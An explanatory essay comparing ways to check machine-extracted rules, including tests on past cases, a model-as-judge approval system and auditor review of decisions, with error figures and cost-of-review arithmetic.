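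Models wrote the labels used in these tests, so the scores measure how well the rules agree with the models, not with chemists. If the models mislabel a whole group, a pattern that repeats the mistake passes. A correct pattern for another class may also count as a false match, and the third step would then wrongly change it.

To find wrong labels, Armstrong and colleagues trained a small classifier on the reactions' structures and flagged the 600 of 30,802 test set labels that conflicted with its predictions. A language model then helped them separate real errors from unclear boundaries between classes. They counted 102 real errors, or 0.33% of the test set, including reductions labelled as oxidations, the opposite process. This method finds labels that differ from those of similar reactions, so it can miss a mistake that all the similar reactions share.

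Three chemists also graded labels for 69 of the academic reactions, without being told which system had produced each label. They judged 8.2% of the models' labels wrong, against 7.2% for NameRXN, a commercial classifier whose rules people built up over more than a decade. They rated 82.6% of the models' labels fully correct, against 61.8% for NameRXN, whose labels were often too vague.

The chemists judged 4.3% of labels wrong where the existing rules covered the reaction, and 16.7% where the models had to label it afresh. Even the lower figure is 13 times the 0.33% from the automatic check, so that check probably misses many errors. The comparison is rough, because the chemists graded different reactions and the 4.3% is only six of 141 gradings.

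### Why a wrong label costs less than a wrong payment

A wrong reaction label doesn't change the patent record it describes, so once someone has corrected the rule, software can label everything again. The classifier typically takes 6 to 7 milliseconds per reaction, so labeling all 665,901 one after another would take roughly 80 minutes. The online shop can also rerun its corrected rule on last week's orders, but that can't undo a late delivery.

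*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula for when human review is worth its cost. It concerns fields that software reads from financial documents, but it also works for rules. If *q* is the chance that a rule is right, *L* the loss from a wrong one, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that a rule is still wrong after review, then review pays when

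(1 − *q*) × *L* > *c* + *r* × *L*

Suppose 2% of rules are harmful, each review costs $20, and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful rules. Then *r* is 0.6%, and review saves money only if a harmful rule costs more than 20 ÷ (0.02 − 0.006), or about $1,430.

The dollar amounts in this comparison are invented. A bad labelling rule might cost $50 to find and rerun. Without review, the average loss is $1 per rule, so a $20 review would be a waste. The shop's rule wrongly cancelled 1,200 orders, and at $10 each the loss would be $12,000. Rules like that would cost an average of $240 each without review and $92 with it. The gap between the two cases is so wide that other reasonable guesses would still favor reviewing the shop's rules but not the labelling rules.

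Review would also be slow. At 15 minutes per pattern, one chemist would need about 31 working weeks to read all 4,964.

A wrong label is easy to correct only until someone relies on it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using the labels to steer models that design new molecules. A model trained on wrong labels would need retraining, and a chemist who spent a week on a bad synthesis route would have lost that time.

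### SAGE: a model approves most of the rules

*SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Centific for projects where people label data. Clients send long guideline documents, and managers usually take two to three days to turn each one into instructions for the staff. SAGE extracted 3,896 rules from 115 of these documents.

SAGE stores each rule as a record with 26 fields and doesn't execute it. A model uses the approved records to write documents such as instructions for labellers, scoring guides and job descriptions. The approval method would work the same way for executable rules.

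Software first checks each record's format. A model then scores the rule from 1 to 5 on clarity, completeness, fit with its intended reader, category and severity. The lowest of the five scores decides what happens:

- If every score is 4 or 5, SAGE approves the rule without a person.
- If any score is 2 or 3, the rule goes to a manager.
- If any score is 1, SAGE rejects the rule.

Using the lowest score stops a high mark for clarity from hiding a low one for completeness. Rules that the model inferred rather than found in the document always go to a person.

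SAGE approved 2,782 of 3,896 rules (71.4%) automatically, sent the other 1,114 (28.6%) to people and rejected none. A low rejection rate makes sense because Sedigin and colleagues intended doubtful rules to go to people. But the judge never gave any rule a score of 1, which suggests that it may use only the upper part of its scale.

To test the judge, Sedigin and colleagues collected 300 annotations from experts who had not seen its decisions. The judge and the experts agreed 93.3% of the time, and the judge's precision was 0.941 and its recall 0.974. These figures imply roughly the following counts:

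| | Experts would approve | Experts would not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge approved** | 224 | 14 |
| **Judge did not approve** | 6 | 56 |

The experts would have held back about 6% of the rules that the judge approved. If that rate holds for all 2,782 automatic approvals, about 160 of them have a fault that an expert would have noticed. The judge approved 14 of the roughly 70 rules that the experts would have held back, or one in five.

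The judge also missed duplicates. The last check that Sedigin and colleagues added, which compares rules with each other, found 117 duplicates, and the judge had already approved 84 of them (72%). It approved almost exactly the same share of all rules, so its scores did not help identify duplicates. The judge reads one rule at a time, so it cannot compare a rule with the others. A duplicate does little harm until someone corrects one copy and leaves the other in force.

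None of the five scores directly measures whether the rule agrees with the client's document. About 125 of the rules (3.2%) had no close counterpart in their source, according to a separate measure of text similarity. Sedigin and colleagues don't say how many of these the judge approved.

When a manager approves a rule without editing it, SAGE saves the decision to help calibrate the judge. This could improve the judge, but it could also make the judge more lenient if tired managers approve rules without reviewing them carefully.

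### Scores that can sort good answers from bad

SAGE uses a model's scores to decide which rules to send to people. This works only if bad rules score lower than good ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested several kinds of score on 10,705 answers from a small language model, about 80% of them correct.

When asked to judge its own answers, the same model used only 13 different scores. Many right and wrong answers therefore shared a score, and no threshold could separate them. When the model gave a score together with each answer, a threshold of 0.5 accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of those accepted were correct, barely better than accepting them all.

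Both kinds of score still looked well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.07. This can happen because a constant score of 80% would be perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers were correct, but it wouldn't show which ones to check. Alves and Vermeersch got better results by training a simple classifier on the model's internal state. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.22, but 95% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted 76% of the correct ones. They used only one small model, and nearly all the questions came from one dataset, so a stronger judge might do better.

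A company can also let only rules above a chosen precision act, leaving other cases to a model. *RuleChef* supports this by recording how often each rule is right on examples held back from training. Precision measured on only a few matches can be misleading. One rule for finding quantities in court decisions was right on both of the examples it matched, but it later also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. RuleChef therefore ranks rules by the lower end of a confidence interval for their precision. At the usual 95% level, a rule with two correct matches out of two scores only 34%, while a rule with 95 out of 100 scores 89%.

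### Trace2Policy: auditors check decisions

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for handling appeals at a large Chinese parcel carrier. When the carrier holds someone liable for a damaged parcel, that person can appeal, and an auditor approves or rejects the appeal. A model extracted 62 rules from records of how two expert auditors worked, and the researchers corrected the rules over eight rounds of tests.

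The carrier used a Python version on 3,349 cases over 22 days, with no model calls. A person wrote that version, guided by a daily analysis of its errors. Zha and colleagues also built a variant in which models diagnose the errors and write the corrections. It cost $5 to $10 per run and was about as accurate as the hand-corrected rules, which took about 70 hours of expert time.

The rules suggest an answer for each appeal, and an auditor decides the case as before. Software collects the cases where the auditor disagreed and groups them by cause, which may be a missing rule, a wrong rule or a conflict between rules. Five or more errors with the same cause trigger a revision, usually of one or two rules, and the revised rules are then rerun on past cases. As in AllPath's queue for share orders, a person approves each action without anyone having to approve the rule.

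Checking a rule's decisions can reveal a mistake that is hard to see in the rule itself. During development, one rule rejected an appeal if the record contained a code for shared liability. But the carrier's system shows the current code, which an auditor may have assigned minutes earlier while handling the same appeal. The researchers found the cause after accuracy fell from 90% to 70% in one round of tests. To catch the mistake by reading only the rule, a reviewer would have had to know that the system shows the current code.

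People who know the work well can also misjudge their own rules. A practitioner replaced the 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without first replaying old cases. The tree averaged 66.8% accuracy on the same 111 cases, compared with 78.9% for the rules it replaced.

The carrier handled about 152 cases a day, so waiting for five errors from a rule that was wrong in 0.5% of cases would take about a week. The delay does little harm while an auditor decides every case, because the auditor can correct each error before it takes effect.

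### Letting confident cases skip review

Zha and colleagues propose that high-confidence cases, meaning those where the program and the auditors agree, can gradually skip the auditor as accuracy improves. They don't give a threshold or report that any cases have skipped review so far.

The program's own confidence rating would be a poor guide to which cases can skip review. On 139 test cases, it rated its confidence "high" for 72 of the 103 it got right and 23 of the 36 it got wrong. If all 95 high-confidence cases had skipped review, 24% of them would have been wrong, close to the 26% expected if the carrier had chosen cases at random.

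Past agreement between people and the program on similar cases is a more promising guide to which cases need review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a method for sorting patients' treatment histories that estimates confidence from how doctors decided similar cases, then sends doctors the patients with the least support. In a simulation, this method needed 28% less review to reach a 5% error rate than selecting patients by the model's stated confidence, and 46% less than selecting them at random.

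But the carrier's auditors see the program's answer before they decide, and some may go along with it. Agreement could then be highest where auditors are least careful, and those cases would be the first to skip review. Zha and colleagues call this the most important caveat about using such decisions to measure accuracy, and recommend a study in which auditors don't see the program's answer.

On 1,462 cases from just before the 22 days, the program was right 77.3% of the time, while approving every appeal would have been right 76.6% of the time. The reported figures imply that about 240 of the program's roughly 330 errors were appeals it approved and the auditors rejected. According to a comment in the program's code, rejecting too many appeals is better than approving too many, because staff can re-examine a rejection but "approval is irreversible". Yet the program approves any appeal that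 its rules can't settle. The carrier should therefore give up review of approvals last.

When Zha and colleagues sent the unsettled appeals to Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points because the model rejected too many valid appeals, so these cases need a person to review them.

When a case skips review, nobody compares the program's answer with an auditor's, so any error in that answer doesn't count towards the five that trigger a revision. The carrier could keep reviewing a random 5% of the skipped cases, but a rule that was wrong in 0.5% of cases would then need about 20,000 cases to produce five known errors, or more than four months at 152 cases a day. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which of a model's labels people should check while keeping the error rate under control. The method can use confidence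 scores even if they are badly calibrated.

### What a random check of 50 rules finds

A company could also read a random sample of its rules instead of all of them. Suppose a rule store has 1,000 rules and 2% of them, or 20, are harmful. If a person checks 50 rules at random, the chance of finding at least one harmful rule is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

On average the sample contains only one of the 20 harmful rules, so 19 stay in force even if the reviewer recognises every harmful rule in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 70% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 51%.

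Increasing the sample to about 150 rules gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful rule, but on average leaves 17 of the 20 in force. To remove 95% of them, the reviewer would have to read about 950 rules. If the reviewer checks 50 rules and finds none harmful, the harmful share could still plausibly be almost 6%, or nearly 60 rules.

A random sample therefore measures the quality of a rule store but does little to improve it. The experts' 300 annotations for SAGE, for example, give a good idea of how often the judge approves a bad rule, but they don't identify the other bad rules it approved. Still, finding a harmful rule among the 50 is a good reason to read every rule from the same document or the same model run.

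The reviewer can find more of the harm by starting with the rules that affect the most cases. In the reaction classifier, the typical class at the third level of detail has 20 reactions and the largest has 74,276, so a mistake in the largest class can affect far more reactions. In a payment system, it would be better to start with the rules that control the most money.

### What each scheme would miss

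The shop's rule for cancelling orders, which counts refunds as chargebacks, is a useful test of all three schemes.

| | Test on past cases (reaction classifier) | Model as judge (SAGE) | Review of decisions (Trace2Policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it examines** | What the rule matches | The rule's wording | The rule's verdicts |
| **What it misses** | Mistakes that the labels share, and kinds of case missing from the data | Clear rules that are wrong, and duplicates | Mistakes that auditors accept, and mistakes in cases that skip review |
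| **When it finds an error** | Before the rule runs | Before the rule runs | Before the act if an auditor decides the case, otherwise afterwards |
| **The shop's rule** | Found, if past orders have reliable fraud labels | Probably approved | Found within the first hour, if staff check every cancellation |

A judge like SAGE's would probably approve the rule, because its wording is clear and complete.

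The test on past cases would miss wrongly cancelled orders if the shop had taken its fraud labels from the rule's own earlier cancellations, because those orders would count as correct matches.

Checking decisions would work fastest. The rule wrongly cancels 200 orders a day, so staff who checked every cancellation would see five mistakes in a little over half an hour. They would need to check only the 250 orders a day that the rule marks for cancellation, not all 40,000. They would not see the fraudulent orders that the rule lets through, but the shop would learn about those from chargebacks.
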